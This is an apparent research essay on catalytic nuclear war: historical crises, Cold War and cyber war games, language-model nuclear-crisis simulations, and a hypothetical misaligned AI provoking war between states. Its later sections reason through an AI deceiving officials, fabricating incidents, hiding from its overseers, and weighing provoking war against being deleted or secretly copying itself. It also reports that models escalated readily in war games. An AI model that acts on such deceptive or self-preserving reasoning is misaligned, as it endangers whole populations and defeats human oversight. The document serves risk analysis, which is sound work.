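| Small states' nuclear plans, 1973–90 | Planned at most | Not part of the plan | No | No | Meir refused; South Africa never began its second phase |
| South Atlantic flash, 1979 | Probably a test, not an attack | No state officially named | No | No attack | No harm done and no agreed culprit |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A harmless launch | The United States, for minutes | No, only an alert | No | Radar showed the rocket heading out to sea |
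| Fabricated statements, 2008–17 | Yes | Yes | An air force alert, a tweet and a blockade | No | Phone calls and denials, except in Qatar's case |
| Militant attacks in India, 2001–25 | Yes | Disputed | Raids, air strikes and missiles from 2016 | Signals only | Limited aims, American pressure and ceasefires |
| False reports, 2019 and 2025 | Yes | By the public and the media | None known | No | Officials could check |
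| Ukraine, 2022 | Staged videos and a stray missile | Russia, for hours, at Przewodów | None by NATO; Russia invaded anyway | No | NATO had time and evidence from the crash site |

The fighting between India and Pakistan is the only case in which one nuclear-armed state fired on another, and the two governments still disagree about whether a third party was involved. In 1995, in 2008 and at Przewodów, somebody found out in time that there was nothing to retaliate for. But in 2019 and 2025, India and Pakistan both thought they had good reason to fight, and they fought and then stopped. So nearly all the evidence about the fourth step comes from these two countries.

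### The crises we can study

Every nuclear crisis since 1945 has ended without nuclear use, so we have no failures to compare with the successes. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, calls this survivorship bias and warns that restraint may be more fragile than it looks. The record is still some evidence that restraint is robust, because many historians would have survived a limited nuclear exchange and written about it, but it is weaker evidence than people tend to assume.

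Suppose every serious crisis carries the same independent risk of nuclear use. After 20 crises without any, we still couldn't rule out a risk of 14% in each, because a risk that high would produce such a record about one time in twenty:

0.86^20 ≈ 5%.

Ruling out a risk of 1% by the same standard would take about 300 crises.

The choice of cases adds another bias. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, notes that scholars rely heavily on two rivalries, the American–Soviet one and the Indian–Pakistani one. Catalysts are also hard to count. Historians might mistake a conventional war started by a catalyst for an ordinary war, and probably nobody would hear of a catalyst that failed at the planning stage.

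### How rarely fear of attack starts a war

Wars in general give a much larger sample. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter searched a standard list of 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980 for pre-emptive ones. He found only three (about 4%), which the Carnegie Council lists as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967.

The count depends heavily on the definition. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* covers 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars and classifies between 19% and 33% of them as pre-emptive or preventive. A preventive war is aimed at a more distant threat, such as a rival that is growing stronger. The two counts are compatible if most of the wars in the larger group were preventive. In that case, a catalyst who fakes the signs of an imminent attack is trying to cause a pre-emptive war, which is the rarer kind.

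Reiter's count of how many wars began with a scare is reassuring, but a catalyst would care about how often a scare leads to war. That is hard to estimate because nobody has a good list of the governments that expected an attack and waited. Israel's government did so in October 1973. It had several hours' warning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack, but Golda Meir refused to strike first because she thought Israel would lose American support.

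Third parties also had a part in two of Reiter's three pre-emptive wars. The First World War followed the murder of the Austrian archduke by a Bosnian Serb whom Serbian officers had helped to arm. In May 1967 the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria, and Egypt moved its army into Sinai. Historians disagree about why Moscow did it, and there is no proof that it wanted the war that followed. Pre-emptive wars are rare, but third parties may cause a fair share of them. None of the three wars was between two nuclear-armed states.

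### Officials in Cold War games

War games let researchers study how people decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used records, many of them declassified, from 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972. The players included senior civilian and military leaders. They decided against launching nuclear attacks and explained why in recorded discussions afterwards, and Pauly sorted the reasons they gave.

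According to Ludvik (2019) in *Article Review 120*, players mentioned fear of retaliation in twelve games, doubts about nuclear weapons' usefulness in nine, and their country's reputation in eight. Ethics came up in three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one. Several reasons could appear in the same game, but in five games fear of retaliation was the only one.

Some players found the games realistic. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, had played in games that Schelling designed shortly before the Cuban missile crisis, and remarked during the crisis that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". The designers of another game tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still didn't see how using them would deter further attacks.

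Ludvik finds roughly a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. He also points out that the published scenario descriptions are very short. One says only "Poland crisis", and if Soviet troops were only suppressing a revolt in that game, it is not surprising that the Americans didn't launch their missiles. But he accepts Pauly's finding that senior players were much more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Opinion polls may therefore be a poor guide to what leaders would do.

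Pauly's method may also undercount moral reasons, because it relies on what people said. An official who is horrified by a nuclear strike may well tell colleagues that it wouldn't work, since that argument is more likely to persuade them. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) finds that moral judgement did emerge as people played RAND's games in the mid-1950s.

### Games with an unreliable command system

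Most of these players could assume that their orders would reach their forces. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game that removed this assurance for some players. The game was run between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams, and each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally strong rival. The players included officers, officials, students and technology workers, and most were American.

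The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the rival had such a weapon against them. A third group faced both conditions, and a fourth faced neither. In the first scenario, the rival took over a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

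No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. All of those teams had the cyber weapon. Among teams that had it, 21% of those that were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that were. Only about eight teams used nuclear weapons, but if the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance that all eight would have had it is below 1%.

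In the second scenario, 48% of players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear use. They doubted their own weapons would work. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use their missiles before losing control of them, although Steinbruner's warning about the American command system might have suggested they would.

Some vulnerable teams, though, gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch or planned to automate the launch, which would help a catalyst. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a hacker in a third country could set off a nuclear strike on the rival without deceiving any national leader.

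The game can't show whether players would have blamed the right attacker, since they knew who had the cyber weapon. The teams also faced no live opponent. Each wrote one plan per scenario and never saw a response to it.

### Five reasons for restraint

Of the possible explanations, fear of retaliation has the most support in Pauly's records, and it fits South Asia fairly well. India chose militant sites for its first strikes in 2019 and 2025, and Pakistan says its own pilots deliberately missed in 2019. Fear of retaliation explains less well why Meir turned down Dayan's proposal for a nuclear demonstration in 1973, because Egypt and Syria had no nuclear weapons, although their Soviet patron did.

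Many scholars think a norm against nuclear use has developed since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls it the nuclear taboo and regards it as a moral prohibition as well as a matter of prudence. Ludvik reads Pauly's few references to ethics as evidence against the taboo. That seems hasty, because eight of the games included worries about reputation, and using nuclear weapons would damage a government's reputation only if others thought it was wrong. The norm is also consistent with the dirty-bomb scare of October 2022, when India's defence minister told Shoigu that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons.

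Two recent works differ on how strong such inhibitions are. *Politically Unthinkable* argues that scenarios of nuclear use should include how politically difficult it is to cross the threshold, a difficulty that would make restraint stronger than many war plans assume. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) explores biases that may raise support for nuclear use, such as psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

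The availability of conventional options probably explains the most in the case of India and Pakistan. Since 2016 India has been able to punish Pakistan visibly with commandos, aircraft or missiles, Pakistan has been able to hit back, and both governments have told their publics that they won. Neither government needed to use nuclear weapons to satisfy the demand for a response.

Having time to verify mattered most in 1995, in 2008 and at Przewodów. Doubt about who was to blame fits the 1979 flash, but it explains little in South Asia. India had its best evidence after the Mumbai attack but did not strike, and it had published very little evidence when it fired cruise missiles in 2025.

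A catalyst could overcome some of these obstacles by lying well. A convincing forgery removes doubt, and good timing leaves no time to check it. Fear of retaliation and the norm against nuclear use would still discourage it even if the deception were perfect. Conventional options make the third step easier but the fourth less necessary.

### When restraint might fail

The confidence that McClafferty found in India and Pakistan after 2025 is an example of the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s. If secure nuclear forces make all-out war unlikely, states may feel safer fighting smaller wars.

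Johnson contrasts two readings of the paradox. On the "red-line" reading, the nuclear stalemate reliably limits the fighting, so a small war has a negligible chance of becoming nuclear. On the "brinkmanship" reading, states deliberately use the danger of losing control to pressure each other, and sometimes they may lose control. Johnson favours the second reading, but he supports it with fictional scenarios, which can show that a path to nuclear war is plausible without showing how likely it is.

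The paradox complicates Schelling's case for secure forces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secure arsenals raise the chance of conventional retaliation from 20% to 80% and lower the chance that the fighting then becomes nuclear from 10% to 5%. The overall risk of nuclear war by this route would rise from 2% to 4%, even though each conventional war would be less likely to become nuclear.

Snyder also listed events that could upset a stable balance, including a limited nuclear strike by the opponent and a conventional war that one side is in danger of losing. Such a war was a real worry in 2022, when Ukraine threatened to trap Russian troops near Kherson. South Africa had built its nuclear plan around a similar fear.

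In the RAND study *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) tried to work out how a leader in such a position might think. He began by writing short stories that led plausibly to a nuclear first strike. He then compared them with psychological research on errors in reasoning and organised the results into a model of a leader's decision. Most of the paths to a first strike involved desperation and fatalism rather than calculation.

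Davis identified three dangerous ideas: that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy will almost certainly strike first, and that going second would be much worse than going first. In the earlier formula, the first two raise q and the third raises S relative to F. But Davis expected frightened people to fix on the best or worst case instead of averaging, so a leader might strike well below the formula's threshold.

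Davis thought that worldly politicians, a range of advice and careful staff work would usually correct such ideas. These protections weaken if leaders hand decisions to military commanders, as some teams did in the study by Schneider and colleagues. Davis acknowledged that nobody can test such models against real first strikes, so his work is better at showing how restraint could fail than how often it would.

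None of the eight cases included a nuclear attack. Such an attack would weaken several reasons for restraint. Someone would already have broken the norm against using nuclear weapons, and a conventional response to the loss of a city might seem far too weak. The victim would still fear retaliation, and it would still have time to investigate if its forces had survived.

### Language models playing nuclear crises

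In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the position of Pauly's officials. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models tested tended to escalate, with rare cases of nuclear use.

Payne's results were far more extreme. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a list running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

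All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through a simulated accident in which the game randomly made its chosen action more violent. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate moves. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often in games with a deadline: in all of them, compared with 17% of its games without one.

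Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models to choose a course of action for real countries in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap comes from repetition. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions between the two sides. At 2% per decision, the chance of at least one nuclear use in a game would be

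1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%.

That is still only half of Payne's figure. His rules probably explain much of the remaining difference, because the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a side could win the game by gaining enough of it.

The answers also change for reasons that should not matter. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in nearly every condition.

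These results matter even if no government lets a model launch weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, but a leader's staff might still use a model to assess a crisis or draft options. Davis counted on staff work to correct dangerous ideas. A model that readily suggests nuclear threats could reinforce those ideas instead, and an official who asked only once would not know that the same question might get a different answer the next time.

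These games don't establish what a model would recommend in a real crisis, because the models faced invented situations with fixed options, and newer models may behave differently. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay criticises the King's College work as too abstract. In his own simulations of wars involving the United States, China and Russia, nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and it often stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, but the agreement is weaker evidence because he had also given the model lessons from war games.

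## How an AI could act as the third party

In all of these simulations, the models played a belligerent or advised one, whereas a catalyst is an outsider. The best-known argument that AI makes such outsiders more dangerous is in James Johnson's *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). Johnson returned to an idea that many people had dismissed as unworkable, and argued that tricking two nuclear powers into a war was becoming a more accessible alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon or a dirty bomb. His catalysts are people who use AI as a tool. The Arms Control Association's review of his later book describes them as states without nuclear weapons or non-state groups.

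### Johnson's three scenarios

Johnson summarised his article for the Modern War Institute at West Point and included three fictional scenarios:

1. A group carries out a cyber operation against two rival states and makes each believe the other was responsible. One of them decides that an attack is coming and strikes first. The other sees only unprovoked aggression.
2. During a tense period, someone floods social media and public mapping sites with false evidence that a state is moving its mobile missile launchers. Its rival can't tell whether the evidence is real. Under pressure from its military, the rival launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.
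3. A government hires hackers to make a deepfake of another country's commanders plotting a surprise attack on their rival. The hackers leak it into the rival's intelligence systems, which use AI to collect and analyse material, and the rival strikes.

Johnson gives several reasons why such plots might work better now than in the Cold War. Officials receive far more data than they can check, and people who are overloaded and short of time fall back on intuition. They may also trust a computer's conclusions too much (automation bias). Cyberattacks are hard to trace. In many countries, nuclear and conventional forces share communications, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other.

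These are reasonable points, but they mostly concern the provocation and the blame. Each scenario covers the step from a doubtful report to a military strike in about a sentence, though most of the real cases stopped at that step. A government worried about missile launchers would presumably check them with its own satellites before attacking. Johnson accepts that his launcher plot could fail, because software might expose the fake or the accused state might reassure its rival privately. He opens his summary with the 2016 AWD News story, whose most serious consequence was a tweet.

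Most writing on AI and nuclear risk is about the systems that armed forces use themselves, not about AI as a third party. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, for example, outline six ways in which AI in or around nuclear command systems, or directed against them, could make escalation more likely. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, imagined a "flash war" over Taiwan in which American and Chinese advisory systems react to each other's moves and take the two countries from a collision at sea to the brink of a nuclear exchange in less than 90 minutes. No outsider planned that war, and either government could reduce the danger by changing its own systems, whereas neither controls a catalyst.

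### An AI with its own aims

The catalyst could be a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how such a system could arise. Training rewards an AI for what it does, but developers mostly can't see why it does it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

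Few writers have argued at length that such a system might set two nuclear powers against each other, so this section assembles the case from several works. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2016 essay by Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Gloor suggested that a superintelligent AI could offer copies of its code to other countries, preferably those with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world. Schelling's problem could also arise with an AI as one of the two sides. Rendall and colleagues write that an AI expecting people to shut it down, and people expecting an AI to take over, might each have a reason to strike first.

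*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which an AI bribes and frightens an employee into stealing a more powerful system for it. A world war follows between people who accept the AIs as their government and people who don't. But these AIs announce themselves, so they are belligerents rather than catalysts.

A 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to describing an AI catalyst. One of its three routes to nuclear use is deception by an AI. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the deception could be "soft", such as messages about an adversary that persuade leaders they need to use nuclear weapons, or "hard", such as false technical data or signals.

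The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own. But a catalyst would need much less ability than it would take to take over the world. The man who telephoned President Zardari needed only a phone and an office that did not check the call carefully.

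### Smaller nuclear states

An AI could offer to help a small nuclear state, as Gloor imagined, or it could deceive one.

To be accepted as an ally, an AI would have to convince a government that it was not a hostile intelligence service setting a trap, which most governments would assume. It would then have to provide something valuable, such as intelligence or cyber weapons, and the government would have to take bigger risks as a result. South Africa is a partial precedent for this risk-taking. Its operations in Angola became much more frequent once it had a usable nuclear device, although the device was only one possible reason.

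In the deceptive version, an AI would try to persuade leaders that they were losing a war. South Africa's emergency plan, for instance, depended on its leaders' view of the military balance. An AI that already sorted such leaders' intelligence or drafted their briefings would be well placed to influence that view. The nearest precedent is Dayan's proposal of October 1973, made when he thought Israel might be close to destruction. Meir turned it down, and a single sceptic with a veto could likewise stop a deceived government. Even if that government did threaten to use its weapons, its patron might respond as Washington did to Pakistan in 1990, by sending a mediator and later cutting off aid.

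Automating nuclear launches could remove the person who can veto them, so a catalyst would need to satisfy only the conditions programmed into the machine. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if the country's leaders were dead. Some teams in the war game by Schneider and colleagues also chose to automate their launches.

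### Terrorist groups

An AI could try to start a nuclear war through terrorists who had only ordinary weapons. Attacks by gunmen have repeatedly brought India and Pakistan into confrontation. The AI would need to find a group already willing to attack and provide something the group lacked.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, studied how AI might help people who are already planning attacks. They think AI is likely to increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, because a lone attacker can get advice that adapts to the situation without having to trust an accomplice. They are less sure that attacks would become more severe, since the physical obstacles remain. If an AI instigated the attack, the attackers might never learn that it was an AI. But groups that have survived for years tend to be suspicious of helpful strangers, who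 often turn out to be informers.

The closest precedent is the Mumbai attacks, whose plan Ilyas Kashmiri allegedly reshaped to start a war between India and Pakistan. This channel gets closer to nuclear war than the others because the middle steps are now fairly easy. India usually blames Pakistan after a major attack, perhaps with good reason, and since 2016 it has often retaliated. The plot would probably fail at the last step, escalation to nuclear war, since all the fighting so far has stayed conventional. A nuclear explosion in a city might change that, but the group would still have to get plutonium or enriched uranium, which persuasion and planning can't produce.

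A conventional war could also have wider consequences than before. Kempkey and colleagues note that India and Pakistan have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. They warn that the Cold War does not prove such entanglements are safe. In their view, the superpowers avoided war, sometimes narrowly, by managing a constant risk, and they had hours to decide.

### Staged incidents

Fabrication is the channel that requires the fewest resources. The AI would need a believable falsehood, a way to get it to officials who would act on it, and a moment when they couldn't check it. AI clearly helps with the first, because it can produce a false video, a matching phone call and supporting documents together, while the 2008 impostor had only his voice.

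That call and the 2017 hack in Qatar are the nearest precedents. The caller's deception failed once Rice spoke to the real Mukherjee, and a better imitation would not have prevented their conversation. To keep a deception like that going, an AI would have to stop the two governments and all their allies from talking to each other, or discredit everything they said. The hack led to a blockade, but only because Qatar's neighbours already wanted to isolate it.

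False technical data would be more dangerous, because a warning of incoming missiles gives officials only minutes to respond. In the closest precedent, an American training tape caused a false warning in 1979, and officers identified the error by checking satellites that the tape had not affected. An AI would have to get into two separate systems and make their false readings agree. That is far harder than fooling a minister on Twitter, and the AI would probably fail to falsify the second sensor's readings.

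An AI could also cause a real incident. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) considers a third party that hacks one side's autonomous weapon during a limited war and uses it to attack targets its owner had deliberately spared. The victim would correctly identify the weapon but blame the wrong government, as with stolen plutonium. The owner's denial would be hard to believe because the weapon was its own. The nearest thing to a precedent is the Indian drone that may have come down in the Kirana Hills in 2025, which did not lead to nuclear use. Hijacking a weapon in this way looks like the worst kind of staged incident, because the two sides would already be fighting and would have the least reason to believe each other.

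AI also gives a catalyst something new to lie about. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself and about to give the rival a decisive advantage. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that people might start a war because they mistakenly believed they were in a situation that justified one. A false report of such a breakthrough would be difficult to disprove, because satellites can count missile launchers but can't show how capable an AI is. But the report would not make an attack seem minutes away, so the government would have time to investigate.

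### What RAND tested

Researchers at RAND studied whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario involving nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change.

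In the nuclear case, they considered three routes: a government deliberately gives AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI deceives the people who make them, or an AI gains unauthorised control. The Sociable quotes the report as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". According to Vermeer, even an AI that launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely leave survivors. People are too numerous and spread out to target directly. Burning cities and forests would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

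The team did not dismiss the other threats so easily. It could not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens, and it calculated that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. But it concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction by any of these means unless it had four things:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
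3. The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.
4. The ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

Human extinction would require killing almost everyone. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, enough to revive the species. A nuclear war could therefore kill billions and destroy every functioning government without causing extinction. RAND's finding is about what happens after the missiles are launched, so it is not evidence that an AI could not get them launched.

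The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, made a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It notes that the full RAND report treats AI deception of people with nuclear authority as a serious risk, and argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. That is a fair point about takeover, but it doesn't apply very well to a catalyst. The Dutch knew who was attacking them and could surrender to that army, whereas an AI that stays hidden while two governments fight can't accept a surrender from either.

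An AI catalyst would also need much less than the four requirements on RAND's list. It would have to deceive governments, but those governments would supply the weapons and give the orders, and human extinction would not have to be its goal. It would need to operate without people only if survival was one of its goals and the war was large enough to kill the people who maintained it.

### Why an AI might want a war

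Most AI systems ought to care whether a nuclear war happens. RAND researchers thought that if enough people died in a pandemic, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. A large nuclear war would do much the same damage faster, because data centres need electricity, replacement chips and technicians. Rendall and colleagues report that many writers argue an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it survives and has resources. If so, even a misaligned AI with no concern for people has a strong reason to avoid nuclear war. This is the old argument that a catalyst would endanger itself, and it seems stronger for an AI than for a Cold War government, which didn't need a power grid to stay alive.

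One reply is that the AI might want only a limited war. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that small wars could push governments to deploy AI before it is safe and give it more authority, which a misaligned system might welcome. Location would matter too, because a war between the United States and China could cut off the AI's supply of advanced chips, a large share of which come from Taiwan. A war between India and Pakistan would do less direct damage to the AI industry, and those two countries are also easier to provoke. But this reply only explains why an AI might want conventional retaliation. That would give it most of the benefit, and it would still have good reason to hope the fighting stopped there. Nuclear war would happen if the AI lost control of the escalation, as human governments might.

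An AI with its own infrastructure would no longer depend on people. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the AI that steals a more powerful system worries early on that a disaster could kill the people who supply its electricity. The AIs begin to kill the surviving humans only after building a fleet of robots and a self-contained economy. Building these first makes sense, but it also weakens the case for a catalytic war. An AI with its own mines, factories and power stations would have other ways to get what it wanted, and those facilities would also be vulnerable to nuclear weapons.

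The AI might also be indifferent to its own survival. A system whose goal ends on a particular date has no reason to survive past it, and one that expects to be deleted anyway may believe it has little to lose, as Omar Saeed Sheikh may have believed in a Pakistani prison. The formula for striking first can be adapted to the second case. Suppose an AI counts its own destruction as a loss of 100 and thinks a war would have a 60% chance of destroying it, an expected loss of 60. Provoking the war looks better than waiting only if the AI thinks its chance of being deleted is above 60%. But if it could secretly copy itself to another computer at an expected loss of 10, copying would be better than war however likely deletion was. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would find war attractive only if it had no option with a smaller expected loss.

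The most convincing reply is probably that war could be a by-product of some other goal, since this requires no strange motive. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without having anything against ants. An AI trying to win a propaganda campaign, move a market or distract its overseers might fabricate an attack, and might misjudge or ignore how two frightened governments would respond. AWD News seems to have unintentionally prompted Pakistan to issue a reminder that it has nuclear weapons. A war that began this way would not strictly be catalytic, since nobody would have meant to start it, but the governments involved would face the same false evidence. Such an AI would be less dangerous in one respect than one that wanted war, because it would have no reason to wait for the worst moment or to try again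 if the first fabrication failed to cause a war.

### A hundred attempts

A system that did want a war could try many times, so the chance of success in any one attempt matters less than how the attempts add up. Suppose, with entirely invented numbers, that the AI can always stage its provocation. Blame sticks to the wrong state in 20% of attempts, retaliation follows in 30% of those, and 2% of the retaliations lead to nuclear use. The chance per attempt is

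0.2 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

With a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one leads to nuclear war is

1 − 0.9988^100 ≈ 11%.

Now suppose that each failure carries a 10% chance of exposure, and that exposure ends the campaign. After each attempt, the chance that there has been no war and the AI can try again is 0.9988 × 0.9, or about 0.899. Adding up the chances over a hundred possible attempts gives

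0.0012 × (1 − 0.899^100) / (1 − 0.899) ≈ 1.2%.

The AI now gets about ten attempts on average. Raising its limit from a hundred attempts to a million would hardly change the result, because somebody would almost certainly catch it long before it reached either limit.

| Invented assumptions | Chance of at least one nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 100 independent attempts, no exposure | 11% |
| The same, with a 1% chance of exposure after each failure | 7% |
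| The same, with a 10% chance of exposure after each failure | 1.2% |
| 100 attempts that all face the same obstacle, no exposure | 2% |
| Up to 10 attempts in a severe crisis, with a 10% chance of exposure after each failure | 7% |

The fourth row shows why independence matters. The 2% chance that retaliation turns nuclear could be a separate small risk in each conflict. It could also reflect our uncertainty about restraint, with a 98% chance that restraint always holds against this kind of provocation and a 2% chance that it always fails. A single attempt has a 0.12% chance of success under either interpretation. But under the second, repeated attempts can never raise the total chance of success above 2%, because every attempt fails if restraint always holds.

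One attempt can also make another more likely to succeed, as Schelling feared. The last row assumes a crisis in which the false blame is believed 40% of the time, retaliation follows in 60% of those cases, and 5% of the retaliations turn nuclear. Each attempt then has a 1.2% chance of starting a nuclear war, ten times as high as before. Ten well-timed attempts are about six times as dangerous as a hundred in calmer conditions with the same risk of exposure. Kempkey and colleagues point out that treating connected risks separately can understate or overstate the total danger, because some risks reinforce each other while others share a cause and get counted twice.

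The real chance of exposure is hard to judge. In the cases from 2008 to 2017, people usually recognised the fake within days but took much longer to find out who made it. Reuters linked AWD News to an Iranian operation after two years, and nobody has proved who telephoned Zardari. A 10% chance of identification after each failure might be too high for a careful catalyst. But even when nobody identifies the catalyst, a failed attempt makes officials more suspicious of the next call or video, which would lower the 20% chance that blame sticks.

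An AI plotter could be easier to discover than a human one, but harder to stop. If it runs on its developer's computers, the developer can keep records of what it writes and does, and might discover the plot before either target government notices anything. But if the AI has copied itself elsewhere, finding one copy might not end the campaign.

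## What AI systems have done so far that bears on the question

No known AI system has tried to provoke a war between states, so nobody can replace those invented probabilities with measured ones. But researchers have tested several of the abilities an AI catalyst would need. Models can shift political opinions and produce fakes that many people accept, and in July 2026 a model invented several people to deceive a real person. Most of this evidence is about producing a lie and getting someone to believe it, with very little about what a government would do afterwards.

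### Changing people's minds

Experiments on AI persuasion usually have people chat with a model about a political question, then compare their opinions with those of people who had no such chat. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did this with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. On a 100-point scale, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. This implies a shift of about 7 points from the message and about 10 from the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

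*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI had sizeable effects on people's political behaviour as well as on their opinions.

Ten points is a large shift for a political argument. If a conversation could raise a leader's estimate of the chance of an enemy attack by that much, a leader who started at 55% would pass the 60% threshold for striking first, but one who started at 20% would still be far below it. A model could more plausibly influence leaders by drafting their briefings than by talking to them, since few would spend long with an unfamiliar chatbot. A briefing resembles the written message, which had about 70% of the conversation's effect.

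These comparisons favor the AI, because the experiments mostly test members of the public on familiar domestic issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, recruited participants online and had four companies' chatbots argue about the minimum wage or college tuition for immigrants. The participants had little at stake and no advisers to contradict the chatbot. An official deciding whether to blame a country for an attack can check a chatbot's claims with rival agencies, satellite images and phone calls. We don't know how much of the persuasive effect would remain under those conditions.

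### Recognising fake voices and faces

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether recordings of speech were real. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. But they recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. People seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real speech from fake. Players did worst on fakes from commercial services, recognising only 61.3% of them, and these are among the easiest fakes to obtain.

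Suppose an official thinks a recording of an enemy general is equally likely to be real or fake, listens to it and judges it real. If the official is as good as these players, and any fake would have come from a commercial service, the chance that the recording is real rises from 50% to only

0.641 / (0.641 + 0.387) ≈ 62%.

The players rejected more than a third of the genuine recordings, so their suspicion would also make it harder for an innocent government to reassure a frightened one.

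Results for video vary more. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), about 118 people watched silent five-second clips of a single person speaking. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of those made by recent AI video generators, which is close to guessing. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people caught 72% of the fakes and were just as confident about fake videos as about real ones. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), the 31 participants with normal hearing were right 88.0% of the time.

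Part of the difference probably comes from the age of the fakes. Shykula and colleagues found accuracy of 74.5% and 69.8% on two other recent collections of deepfakes. Their own clips showed entirely generated scenes, whereas many older fakes only altered a real person's face. The missing sound may also have made the task harder.

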